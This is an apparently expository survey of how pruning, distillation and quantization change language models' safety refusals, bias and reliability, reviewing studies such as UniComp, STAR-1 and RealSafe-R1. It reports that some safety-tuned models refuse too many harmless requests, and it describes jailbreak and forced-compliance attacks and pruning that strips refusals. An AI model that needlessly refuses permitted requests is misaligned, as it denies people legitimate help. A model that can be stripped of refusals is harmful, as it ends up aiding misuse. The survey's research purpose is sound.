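| BFCL (tool calling) | 44.3 | 55.0 | 55.9 | 67.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.4 | 30.4 | 32.6 | 31.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 80.4 | 79.5 | 66.8 | 84.4 |
| GSM8K | 83.8 | 79.8 | 71.1 | 87.1 |
| MMLU | 69.4 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 70.4 |
| HumanEval | 72.6 | 47.0 | 42.7 | 71.3 |
| MT-Bench | 7.78 | 6.88 | 6.19 | 7.86 |

Both 4B models now beat the larger Llama by more than 10 points on tool calling. The older Minitron 4B also beat it, scoring 53.1, though it has a different parent. NVIDIA's tuning is therefore a more likely cause than pruning Llama. Bolt's lead in tool use probably has a similar explanation. Meta aligned the parent and NVIDIA aligned the compressed models, so the comparison is not matched.

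The aligned 8B model does well against Llama, but the paper gives no score for an aligned version of the 8B model's parent, Mistral NeMo 12B. The paper also doesn't test how any of the aligned compressed models respond to harmful requests.

NVIDIA published the base weights, and anyone who builds on them has to do the alignment. NVIDIA did this for *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B-v1.1*, a later reasoning and tool-calling model built on the width-pruned 4B model.

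### UniComp's tests of reliability

In *UNICOMP* (2026), von Rad, Cao and Geiger tested seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets. The main parent models are the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The distilled models are the two Minitron 4B models and LRC-4B, which was distilled from the Qwen model. LRC-4B was made with Low-Rank Clone, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens* (2025). Low-Rank Clone learns to project the teacher's weight matrices to a smaller size instead of deleting selected channels.

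Thirty of the datasets cover six aspects of reliability. For each aspect, von Rad and colleagues divide the child's score cᵢ on each of N subtests by the parent's score pᵢ and take the average:

S = (100/N) Σᵢ cᵢ/pᵢ

A score of 100 means that the child did as well as its parent on average. The table also includes three scores for capability.

| | Minitron 4B depth | Minitron 4B width | LRC-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
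| Truthfulness | 71.5 | 54.3 | 96.2 |
| Safety | 86.4 | 84.2 | 71.9 |
| Fairness | 69.3 | 75.2 | 124.1 |
| Robustness | 83.8 | 79.1 | 101.5 |
| Privacy | 62.0 | 69.9 | 94.7 |
| Ethics | 81.7 | 86.2 | 94.6 |
| Knowledge | 92.3 | 95.1 | 91.9 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 47.0 | 61.4 | 57.3 |
| Instruction following | 49.4 | 44.7 | 91.1 |

The Minitron models appear to keep their parent's knowledge but lose much of its reliability. This conclusion depends on whether the tested checkpoints were base or aligned models. Von Rad and colleagues don't specify which they tested, saying only that they use instruction-tuned models unless otherwise stated.

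The checkpoints UniComp tested were probably base models. NVIDIA released base weights with the Minitron paper, and UniComp's GSM8K scores are much closer to those of the base models. UniComp reports 30.0 for the depth-pruned model and 51.6 for the width-pruned one, while NVIDIA reported 16.8 and 41.2 before alignment, and 71.1 and 79.8 after it. The poor instruction following also suggests base models, since the aligned width-pruned model had almost matched Llama on IFEval. The MMLU scores are weak evidence for aligned models. The depth-pruned model scores higher, as it did after alignment, but the two models are within 3 points of each other in every version of the test.

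If the Minitron models were base models, UniComp compared models without tuning to a parent that had instruction and safety tuning. The Minitron models were also derived from the base version of Llama, so there was no safety tuning for pruning to damage. The parent refused 87% of requests for help with misuse, and the Minitron models refused 36%, but that gap could come entirely from Meta's tuning. It is a good reason not to deploy the base weights without alignment, but it is weak evidence of how compression affects refusals. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B would be a fairer baseline.

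The width-pruned model's measured loss on TruthfulQA could depend heavily on which parent it is compared with. Sreenivas and colleagues found that it scored only 2.1 points below its base parent (42.9 against 45.0). UniComp compared it with the tuned parent and reported 14.2 against 50.9, although the two papers score the test differently.

The comparison between LRC-4B and its teacher is fairer because both are probably instruction-tuned. The teacher was, and LRC-4B's name lacks the "-B" that its developers add to their pretrained-only models. LRC-4B refused 81.2% of misuse requests, compared with 91.0% for its teacher, which suggests a real but moderate weakening. Either the compression or the supervised tuning could have caused this drop.

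### Problems with the combined scores

UniComp's safety score averages three tests: refusing misuse, resisting jailbreaks, and answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. A model that rarely refuses anything does well on the third. The depth-pruned Minitron model scores 0.41, 1.01 and 1.17 times as high as its parent on these tests, which averages to 0.86. Its safety score is therefore 86, even though its refusals of misuse fell by 59%.

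The jailbreak results look unreliable. The Llama and Qwen parents have the same score, 86.97, and three models derived from Qwen all score 35.00. Such repeats are very unlikely with 1,300 prompts. The automatic judge also agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 sampled jailbreak answers. Without the jailbreak test, LRC-4B's safety score rises from 71.9 to 87.7 and the scores of the depth- and width-pruned Minitron models fall to 79.0 and 75.7, which moves LRC-4B from the lowest of the three to the highest.

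The privacy score is also flawed because its leakage component is a plain average of the refusal rate and two disclosure rates, so disclosing more raises the score. LRC-4B's score benefited from revealing private information from a set of company emails in 8.0% of cases, compared with 3.5% for its parent. Reversing the disclosure rates lowers LRC-4B's privacy score from 94.7 to about 81 and raises the depth-pruned Minitron model's from 62.0 to about 76.

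LRC-4B's fairness score of 124.1 also reflects a single subtest, income prediction, where it scored 1.7 times as high as its parent. On the other two subtests, it matched its parent or scored slightly lower.

Von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between retained capability and safety across 17 compressed models. They conclude that developers have to test safety directly. This is sensible advice, but the correlation is weak support for it because of how the safety score was built.

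UniComp's refusal rates for pruned models are more informative than its combined scores. The pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT removed half the weights from the tuned parents without recovery training. In the 2:4 versions, two of every four neighbouring weights become zero, a pattern that some chips can use to run faster.

| Share of misuse requests refused | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
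| Parent | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| SparseGPT | 80.1% | 81.9% |
| Wanda | 77.9% | 85.9% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 68.3% | 79.4% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 59.5% | 83.8% |

All eight pruned models refuse less often than their parents, whereas UniComp's quantized models stayed within about 3 points of theirs. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) similarly reported that pruning half the weights significantly reduced trustworthiness, while 4-bit quantization preserved it.

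### Why pruning can weaken refusals

Wei, Huang and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They scored each weight of an aligned model for its importance to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to ordinary tasks. Weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary tasks made up about 3% of the model, and removing them broke its refusals while leaving its general ability mostly intact.

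Ordinary pruning doesn't target these weights, but it may give them low scores, for the same reason that NVIDIA's method could undervalue an expert that matters only for refusals: harmful requests are rare in the sample text. Wanda scores a weight as

|Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the summed squares of its input over some sample text. A typical sample is 262,144 tokens of web pages. An input that is active on only a few tokens about dangerous subjects usually has a small norm, so its weights rank low however important they are to refusals.

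An experiment in UniComp supports the idea that the sample text matters. Pruning Llama with SparseGPT and ordinary web text lowered its GSM8K score from 76.8 to 36.9. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science problems as the sample, the pruned model scored 55.0. Adding refusals to the sample might likewise help preserve the model's refusals, but the experiment tested only reasoning and knowledge.

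Untargeted pruning does not seem to damage refusals especially easily, however. Pruning Llama with Wanda cut its GSM8K score by three-quarters and its MMLU score by a third, but its refusals of misuse requests by only a tenth. Some of the remaining refusals may not be real, since a damaged model that writes nonsense also fails to help with misuse. Still, these results suggest that ordinary pruning weakens refusals along with other abilities, whereas Wei and colleagues showed that removing deliberately chosen weights can eliminate refusals with little effect on other abilities.

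The Minitron recipe largely avoids this risk by pruning a base model and aligning it afterwards. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that developers could also prune an aligned model and retrain it on part of its alignment data. That data would need to include refusals.

### Pruning and social bias

Pruning can also weaken trained behaviours other than refusal. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) pruned three instruction-tuned models and asked them 12,148 questions about people, five times each. The context given with each question does not contain the answer. For example, it might describe an old man and a young man, and the question might ask which is forgetful. The correct choice is "unknown", and the other two are a stereotyped answer and its opposite. The table gives results for Wanda, including perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts text.

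| | Stereotyped answers, unpruned | With 50% of weights removed | With 70% removed | Rise in perplexity at 50% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 3.5% | 63% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 28% | 337% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 47% | 657% |

Mistral-7B at 50% pruning is the most worrying case. Its perplexity barely changed, so a routine check would probably miss the problem, but it gave stereotyped answers far more often than the 33% expected from random guessing. The pruned model gave at least one stereotyped answer on 41% of the questions for which the unpruned model had given none.

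Rath and Maliakkal use the term "Smart Pruning Paradox" for their finding that the pruning method that best preserves fluency also amplifies bias most. At 50% pruning, this holds for only one of the three models. At 70%, all three give more stereotyped answers, but Gemma chooses the stereotyped answer 33.2% of the time and "unknown" 33.7% of the time, which is what guessing would produce. Gemma's increase therefore reflects a lost ability to recognise when information is missing rather than a newly acquired bias.

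UniComp's results on the same benchmark also vary by model. Removing half the weights with Wanda lowered Llama's score from 79.2 to 50.5, but Qwen's only from 83.1 to 79.4.

Rath and Maliakkal explain their result with Wei and colleagues' idea that a small, scattered set of weights carries aligned behaviour. Their experiment is consistent with this but doesn't identify any such weights. They also removed only individual weights, which made the models neither smaller on disk nor faster on the hardware they tested. Minitron removes whole channels or layers and then retrains the model, so its effect on bias could be quite different.

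### Pruning to reduce unsafe answers

If removing some weights can weaken refusals, removing others may strengthen them. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, collected safe and unsafe answers from a model and computed Wanda scores separately for each set. They counted only the tokens in the answers, because the unsafe behaviour occurs there. A weight's priority for removal is

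I = S_unsafe / S_safe

A weight that scores 8 on unsafe answers and 2 on safe ones has a priority of 4, while one that scores 8 on both has a priority of 1. The method removes 10% of the weights in one component, recalculates the scores, and repeats until it has removed about 3% of the model. At each step it keeps the five best candidates. The table compares the method with three alternatives on Mistral-7B.

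| | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| DPO | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 |
| Long prompt that puts safety first | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| Removing 3% in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Removing 3% step by step | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

The fall in unsafe answers is far larger than the margin of error. The method also lowered the success rates of four jailbreak attacks from 46–54% to 1–22%. The search matters, since removing the same share of weights in one pass ruined the model.

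The MT-Bench score fell by 0.94, a loss of usefulness that Si and colleagues describe as "minimal". For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B and its width-pruned Minitron version, which has about half as many parameters, differ by 0.90 after alignment. The comparison is rough because the two papers may grade the benchmark differently, but it suggests that the loss is substantial.

The model also refuses 46.0% of harmless requests, up from 22.7%, so part of the safety gain is a general tendency to refuse. But it separates harmful from harmless requests somewhat better than before. Its refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, which widened the gap between the two rates from 33 points to 47.

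Needless refusals rose less in larger models. In Mistral-Small, which has about 22 billion parameters, unsafe answers fell from 15.8% to 3.8% and needless refusals rose from 16.3% to 24.3%. Its MT-Bench score still fell by 0.84.

Removing 3% of individual weights doesn't make a model noticeably faster, so this is a safety treatment, not a form of compression, but it can be applied after compression. On an 8-bit version of Mistral-7B, Si and colleagues reduced unsafe answers from 20.7% to 3.8%, but needless refusals rose from 21% to 41% and the MT-Bench score fell by one point. The faster variant of the method, which follows a single candidate, took under eight minutes and 18 gigabytes of memory on the 16-bit model.

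## Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1: better reasoning and weaker refusals

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six much smaller models, each made by training a small Qwen or Llama model on R1's written solutions. These six models solve far more mathematics problems than ordinary chat models of the same size, but they also comply with far more harmful requests. Most published comparisons include neither R1 nor the original Qwen or Llama model, which makes it hard to tell whether distillation removed the refusals or never taught them.

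### What the small models learned from

Unlike Minitron's distillation, DeepSeek's was ordinary supervised tuning on the text of R1's solutions. For a request x and a written solution y, the loss is

L = −ln p(y | x)

where p is the student's probability. This needs only the text, so teacher and student can have different vocabularies. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, lists 804,745 examples:

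| Subject | Examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1% |
| General (writing, factual questions, role-play) | 177,812 | 6% |

The examples total about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly 170 times the 25 million that NVIDIA used to align Nemotron-49B, and each student trained on them two or three times. None of the categories concerns safety, but some of the general examples come from the tuning data of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, and may include refusals.

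DeepSeek also collected the reasoning solutions before R1's last round of reinforcement learning, which used a safety reward model trained on 106,000 labelled examples. The distilled models therefore learned from a version of R1 without this safety training.

Five of the six students began as base models: Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 at 14 and 32 billion, and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion. Only the 70B student began as a model with safety tuning, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is also the parent of Nemotron-49B.

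Researchers usually compare the distilled models with "Instruct" models, which Qwen or Meta tuned from the same or similar base weights. The Instruct model is the distilled model's starting point only at 70B.

### Higher reasoning scores than the Instruct siblings

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested both sibling models at five sizes. The reasoning score averages five benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The safety score is the share of answers that Meta's Llama Guard classified as safe, averaged over four sets of harmful requests (1,033 requests in total).

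| Model | Reasoning, Instruct | Reasoning, distilled | Safe answers, Instruct | Safe answers, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.1 | 44.2 | 81.6% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 44.9 | 60.4 | 80.7% | 45.4% |
| Llama 8B | 27.4 | 56.3 | 85.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 44.4 | 70.2 | 86.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 51.2 | 74.8 | 88.0% | 68.4% |

The distilled models score an average of 24 points higher in reasoning than their counterparts, with the largest gains in mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the distilled Llama scored 81.0 and its counterpart scored 31.6. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, the five distilled models range from 1.9 points below their counterparts to 10 points above.

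The size of the lead is uncertain because some scores look too low. The Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.6 on HumanEval here, but 72.6 in the Minitron work. The distilled Llama scored 76.8, so it leads by about 40 points or about 4, depending on which Instruct score is used. The distilled models probably lost points too, because Wang, Tu and colleagues always took the most probable next token, which DeepSeek avoids because it makes long reasoning repetitive. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, sampled answers more randomly, and the distilled 7B model scored 93.7 on MATH-500, compared with 86.2 in the test by Wang, Tu and colleagues.

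The improvement comes from R1's solutions, which contain methods that the student would seldom have produced on its own. Compression cannot explain it, since each student has as many parameters as its starting model. The students are still weaker than R1. The distilled 32B model scored 70.0 on MMLU-Pro, while DeepSeek reports 84.0 for R1.

### Safety scores against different starting points

On average, the distilled models answered safely 30 percentage points less often than their siblings. The gap is widest on plain harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 such requests, the 7B Instruct model answered safely 95.5% of the time and the distilled model 36.1%. Their scores were much closer on a set of jailbreak prompts, at 57.2% and 50.0%, because the Instruct model also did poorly there.

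As with the Minitron models, this gap could come entirely from the developers' safety tuning of the sibling. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, come closer to showing what the starting model lost in distillation. They tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on about 22,000 prompts from five safety datasets, including some prompts that use one of 56 jailbreak techniques. They also added text encouraging compliance, either at the end of the request or as a forced opening to the model's answer.

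The R1-distilled family was among the three most vulnerable. But the individual comparisons vary with the starting model:

- The 70B model got much worse. With encouraging text after the request, its attack success rate on the AdvBench dataset was 58.6%, against 7.9% for the Instruct model. Li and colleagues name Llama 3.1 as the starting model where DeepSeek names Llama 3.3, so the baseline may be a close relative, but a difference of 51 points is too large for that to matter much.
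- The 32B model resisted this kind of attack better than its untuned starting model, and the 7B and 14B models showed little improvement over theirs.
- A later model, which DeepSeek distilled from a May 2025 version of R1 onto Qwen3-8B, complied with 9.0% of requests on another dataset, SorryBench, against 16.1% for Qwen3-8B. With a forced opening, the two were nearly equal at 37.3% and 36.5%.

Safety therefore clearly declined only in the one student model that had been safety-tuned before distillation. These results are too narrow to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning distillation systematically degrades safety.

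Model size does not explain the weakness either, and its effect on safety depends on the test. In the STAR-1 results, larger distilled models gave more safe answers. Li and colleagues found that larger models in this family were less safe when ranked by their worst result across attacks. Zhang and colleagues found both patterns on StrongREJECT, which scores harmful compliance from 0 to 1. Without an attack, the score fell from 0.62 at 1.5B to 0.25 at 32B. When an attacking model rewrote the requests, the score rose from 0.48 to 0.73. Larger distilled models seem better at recognising openly harmful requests, but not disguised ones.

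### aiXamine's collapse in robustness

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models in *aiXamine*. They compared R1 distillation with iterated distillation and amplification, the method behind the Cogito models, in which a model learns from improved versions of its own answers. Both methods were applied to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, so the comparison holds model size and family fixed.

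| Score out of 100 | Llama 3.1 8B | R1-distilled Llama 8B | R1-distilled Qwen2.5 14B | R1-distilled Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying adversarially altered text | 56.9 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 65.6 |
| Classifying text in unusual styles | 79.4 | 10.0 | 30.5 | 86.4 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 96.6 | 73.4 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 55.4 | 43.9 | 46.3 | 59.4 |
| Answering harmless requests | 90.3 | 89.2 | 79.4 | 80.5 |

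The score that fell from 56.9 to 2.6 measures accuracy in classifying text that has been slightly reworded to mislead the model, such as a review it must judge as positive or negative, not refusals. Cogito's method lowered this score moderately for Llama and raised it for Qwen. The distilled Llama's loss of 23 points on harmful requests is serious but far smaller than the fall in classification accuracy. The Llama baseline is probably Meta's Instruct version, given its high safety score, so here too the comparison is likely between sibling models.

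Deniz and colleagues blame the training method. They argue that because the student only copies the teacher's text, its probabilities approach 1 for the exact tokens the teacher wrote, so a small change in the input can flip the answer. On-policy distillation, where the student writes and the teacher corrects, would prevent this.

The argument holds for a student that memorises its examples, but the loss does not by itself push probabilities to extremes. Suppose the teacher continues a type of passage with one token 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. A student that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 1.39. Ordinary instruction tuning uses the same loss without probabilities collapsing to extremes.

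Another possible explanation for the low scores is that many responses contained no usable answer. These classification tasks have only two or three possible answers, so random guessing would score at least 33. A score of 10 on text that is merely in an unusual style suggests that answers were often missing. Deniz and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens and always took the most probable token, whereas DeepSeek allows 32,768 tokens and uses sampling. A model that was still reasoning at the limit would score zero. The limit may not fully explain the low scores, because the distilled Qwen3 model did well under the same limit. However, that model's result is also evidence against the idea that copying a teacher's text is enough to cause a collapse. Counting the unfinished answers would help show whether the limit caused the low scores.

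For 50 altered texts, they also compared each model's last-layer activations at the end of the prompt with those of the original model. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the R1 versions averaged 0.09 for Llama and 0.07 for Qwen, and the Cogito versions 0.83 and 0.53. R1 distillation clearly changed the models more. However, those activations determine the first token of the response, so they should differ between a model about to start a long chain of reasoning and one about to give a one-word answer, whether or not the reasoning model is brittle.

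### Why the refusals are weak

The lack of refusals in the training text is enough to explain the scores of the five students that started from base models. They had no safety tuning to forget, and a base model that learns mathematics, code and a little general conversation would be expected to follow instructions without refusing much. The 70B model had learned to refuse before distillation, and forgetting is the best explanation for its weaker refusals. Its training ran for at least 25,000 updates, with little or nothing to preserve the earlier behaviour.

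A third possible explanation is that the students inherited weak refusals from R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 gives harmful responses to a substantial share of unsafe prompts, and it found some evidence that R1 is much less safe than DeepSeek-V3. But a student would inherit this weakness mainly from R1's answers to harmful requests, and over 90% of the training text is mathematics and code.

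The repair experiments distinguish between these two explanations better than any benchmark does. Two research groups had R1 itself write refusals, trained the same distilled students on them, and obtained high refusal rates. R1 was the teacher in both the original distillation and the repair, so what it was asked to write mattered more than how it behaves by default. Zhang and colleagues noticed that R1 often mentions the risks of a request in its reasoning before it complies.

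Reasoning could also weaken refusals directly. Li and colleagues tested this on four models that can answer with or without reasoning, so the weights were the same in both conditions. On SorryBench, the attack success rate was 9.3% without reasoning and 16.3% with it. But they count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer is unsafe, and they acknowledge that their judge tends to flag reasoning that merely discusses harm. The rate with reasoning was 10.8% when only final answers were counted. The increase was larger for Qwen3-32B, from 7.0% to 13.3%, but the average increase was much too small to explain the gap between the distilled models and their siblings.

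The starting model may still matter after safety training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies small Instruct models that learn to reason about safety from larger teachers, including the distilled R1 models, and attributes unsafe behaviour to the student's starting model. A direct test of all these causes would tune two copies of one Instruct model on R1's solutions, one with refusals mixed in and one without.

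### Restoring refusals with 1,000 examples

To build STAR-1, a dataset of 1,000 examples, Wang, Tu and colleagues collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. R1 answered each one with a relevant safety policy in its prompt. GPT-4o then graded the answers for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning, and 2,368 received full marks on all three. The researchers kept 1,000 of these that covered the sources and types of harm evenly.

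Five passes through this set take about 39 updates, or 45 minutes on eight graphics cards for the 8B model. The results were large:

| Distilled model | Safe answers before | Safe answers after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Change on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2 | 43.0 | −1.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4 | 57.4 | +0.5 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3 | 55.2 | +0.3 |
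| Qwen 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2 | 68.8 | +0.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8 | 76.1 | +1.2 |

Safe answers rose by 40 points on average, and the reasoning score fell by 1.1 points. Much of that fall could be noise. Two AIME problems and nine HumanEval programs account for 2.4 of the 3 points that the 7B model lost. MMLU-Pro has enough questions to reliably detect a change of about 0.9 points. The 1.5B model got slightly worse there, the 32B model got slightly better, and the other three did not clearly change.

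Volume mattered less than content. SafeChain, an earlier dataset with 40,000 examples of safety reasoning, raised the 7B model only to 70.6%.

After this tuning, the distilled models gave more safe answers than their Instruct siblings, with 96.1% against 88.0% at 32B. That repeats the unequal comparison behind Nemotron-49B's lead, because only one of the two models received the new training. For three sizes, Wang, Tu and colleagues also tuned the Instruct model on the same 1,000 requests, both with R1's reasoning and with its final answers only:

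| Safe answers after tuning | Instruct, answers only | Instruct, with reasoning | Distilled, answers only | Distilled, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 94.9% | 94.1% | 54.1% | 90.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 97.5% | 93.8% | 79.2% | 93.3% |
| Llama 8B | 97.7% | 91.4% | 89.5% | 94.6% |

When each model gets the format that suits it better, the Instruct models stay ahead by 3 to 5 points. So distillation did not make the distilled models safer than their Instruct counterparts. The table also shows that safety examples work best when they resemble what the model already writes.

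### Needless refusals

Wang, Tu and colleagues noticed that the tuned models also refused harmless requests. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, two of their models avoided needless refusals only 68.9% of the time. The researchers then wrote harmless variants of their 1,000 harmful requests, had R1 answer them, and added the 915 usable examples to the training set. This rate rose to 78.1% and the reasoning score rose from 56.3 to 57.2, but the share of safe answers fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

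The RealSafe-R1 training data contains no harmless examples. Zhang and colleagues gave R1 harmful prompts, told it to refuse when it saw a clear risk, and kept only the explicit refusals. This produced 15,000 examples, a third of them with jailbreak prompts. After one pass through this data, all five students scored 0.00 for harmful compliance on the plain StrongREJECT requests. The 32B model's score on rewritten requests fell from 0.73 to 0.27.

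The next table gives the share of XSTest requests that each model fully refused. The gap is the difference between a model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests.

| Distilled model | Harmful, before → after | Harmless, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.5% → 85.5% | 18.0% → 72.0% | 17.5 → 13.5 points |
| Qwen 7B | 35.5% → 98.0% | 8.4% → 88.8% | 27.1 → 9.2 |
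| Llama 8B | 24.5% → 87.0% | 6.8% → 35.6% | 17.7 → 51.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 24.5% → 87.0% | 4.8% → 23.6% | 19.7 → 63.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 26.5% → 81.0% | 4.8% → 18.8% | 21.7 → 62.2 |

The rise in needless refusals seems larger in all of these models than the slight increase Zhang and colleagues describe. The 7B model now refuses nearly everything that sounds dangerous and is worse than before at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The three largest models have become much better at this, although they also refuse more harmless requests.

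Size alone probably doesn't explain this difference, since the 7B and 8B models are almost equally large. The two worst results come from students that began as Qwen2.5-Math. A model specialised in mathematics may have learned less about which ordinary requests are dangerous, and so may judge them more by their wording.

### Whether safety has to cost reasoning

Researchers call the loss of ability after safety training the "safety tax". Zhang and colleagues report that their method avoids it, and the average score on five general benchmarks rose by 0.7 points across the five model sizes. But the average falls by 0.7 points without TruthfulQA, which is closer to a test of honesty than of reasoning. On LiveCodeBench, models of all five sizes solved fewer of the 166 problems after training, with losses of one to six problems. A small loss of ability is therefore more likely than none, though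 the 14B model improved on the other three tests.

Two later methods start from the idea that the loss comes from training a model on text unlike its own. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, have the distilled model write its own safety examples. They steer it toward refusing, use a separate safety model to filter the responses, and then tune the model on those that pass. The argument for this is mathematical. Let p be the model's distribution over responses to a harmful request, S the set of safe responses, and p_S the model's own distribution restricted to S. For any training target q that contains only safe responses,

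KL(q ‖ p) = −ln p(S) + KL(q ‖ p_S)

If 20% of the model's own responses are safe, the first term is ln 5, or about 1.61, for any target. The second term is zero only when the target is p_S, the distribution of the model's own safe responses, so another teacher's refusals add to the distance unless they follow that distribution. In practice, steering distorts the target a little, so it matches p_S only approximately.

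The formula measures how far training moves the model on harmful requests, and it does not guarantee that performance on mathematics is unaffected. Lee and colleagues report substantial safety gains and competitive reasoning performance on R1-distilled and Qwen3 models. On Qwen3-0.6B, their method took about a seventh as long as reinforcement learning, with better safety and similar reasoning performance.

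Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, go further and train without a fixed set of answers. The model answers each request during training, and a frozen copy of it, with safety instructions in its prompt, supplies the target probabilities for every token. With the same data, this balanced safety and reasoning better than training on fixed answers written by either the model itself or an outside teacher. The gains were largest on small models: 8.85 points for the 1.5B R1 model and 5.49 for Qwen3-0.6B. Most of the change occurred in the early tokens, where a response turns toward compliance or refusal, which would explain why reasoning on other subjects suffered less.

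These results suggest that a large loss of reasoning can be avoided. Needless refusals are a more persistent problem. Across aiXamine's models, those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to score worse on answering harmless requests. The correlation was −0.39, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation between models, so there are many exceptions. QwQ-32B, Qwen's own reasoning model, shows the same trade-off in the RealSafe-R1 tests. It refused only 2.8% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 18.8% for the tuned 32B student, but it also refused only 57% of the harmful ones, compared with 81% for the student.

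## Quantized models: stable quality scores and changed safety behaviour

Quantization should be the simplest case for studying how compression affects safety, because it leaves a model's structure unchanged. Researchers agree that a quantized model can keep its benchmark scores while many of its individual answers change, and that 8-bit formats usually change fewer answers than 4-bit ones. They disagree about refusals, with one study finding losses of up to 68 percentage points at 4 bits and another finding small changes in both directions.

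### How rounding can change an answer

Rounding changes a weight by at most half the step between stored values. For weights between −0.7 and 0.7, the maximum error is 0.05 in a 4-bit format and about 0.003 in an 8-bit one. Its effect on the output depends on the input that the weight multiplies. Suppose a layer adds up three inputs with weights of 0.70, −0.32 and 0.04, which a 4-bit format stores as 0.70, −0.30 and 0. If all three inputs are 1, the output changes from 0.42 to 0.40, but if the third input is 10, it changes from 0.78 to 0.40.

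Many quantization methods therefore use calibration data, a sample of text used to measure which inputs tend to be large. GPTQ, a common 4-bit method, rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to keep the layer's output on the sample close to the original. AWQ, the main alternative, rescales the weights that multiply large inputs so that those weights lose less precision. If the third input above is large only for harmful requests, and the sample contains none, neither method specifically protects its weight. Pruning methods calibrated on ordinary web text have the same weakness.

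These errors pass through every layer and slightly shift the final scores for the next token. Suppose that an answer to a harmful request can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure", and that the parent gives them scores of 2.0 and 1.8. The probability of a refusal is

1 / (1 + e^−(2.0 − 1.8)) = 0.55

If quantization changes the scores to 1.85 and 1.95, this probability falls to 0.475. A model that always takes the most probable token now starts with "Sure" and goes on to comply. If the scores had started at 5.0 and 2.0, the same shift would have lowered the probability only from 0.95 to 0.94, and the model would still have refused. A model that samples its tokens would comply with the borderline request 52.5% of the time instead of 45%, a much smaller change than a complete switch from refusing to complying.

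Rounding can also turn compliance into refusal, but a well-aligned parent complies with few harmful requests. If the parent refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and rounding flips 5% of each kind of answer, the quantized model loses about five refusals and gains almost none. On a benchmark where the parent gets some questions right and others wrong, flips in the two directions can cancel out.

### Flips behind stable scores

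*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six quantization schemes with the 16-bit parent on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong, with flips in the two directions largely cancelling out. Only 8-bit GPTQ produced almost no flips.

Quantization can correct enough wrong answers to offset most of the right answers it spoils, even though a wrong answer that changes may still be wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B's gap was 0.76 when its first choice was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. In one 4-bit format, 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones changed. If the parent had 65% right and half of the changed wrong answers became right,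 the quantized model would lose 3.3 points and gain 2.3. Its accuracy would fall by only 1 point, although 5.6% of its answers had switched between right and wrong.
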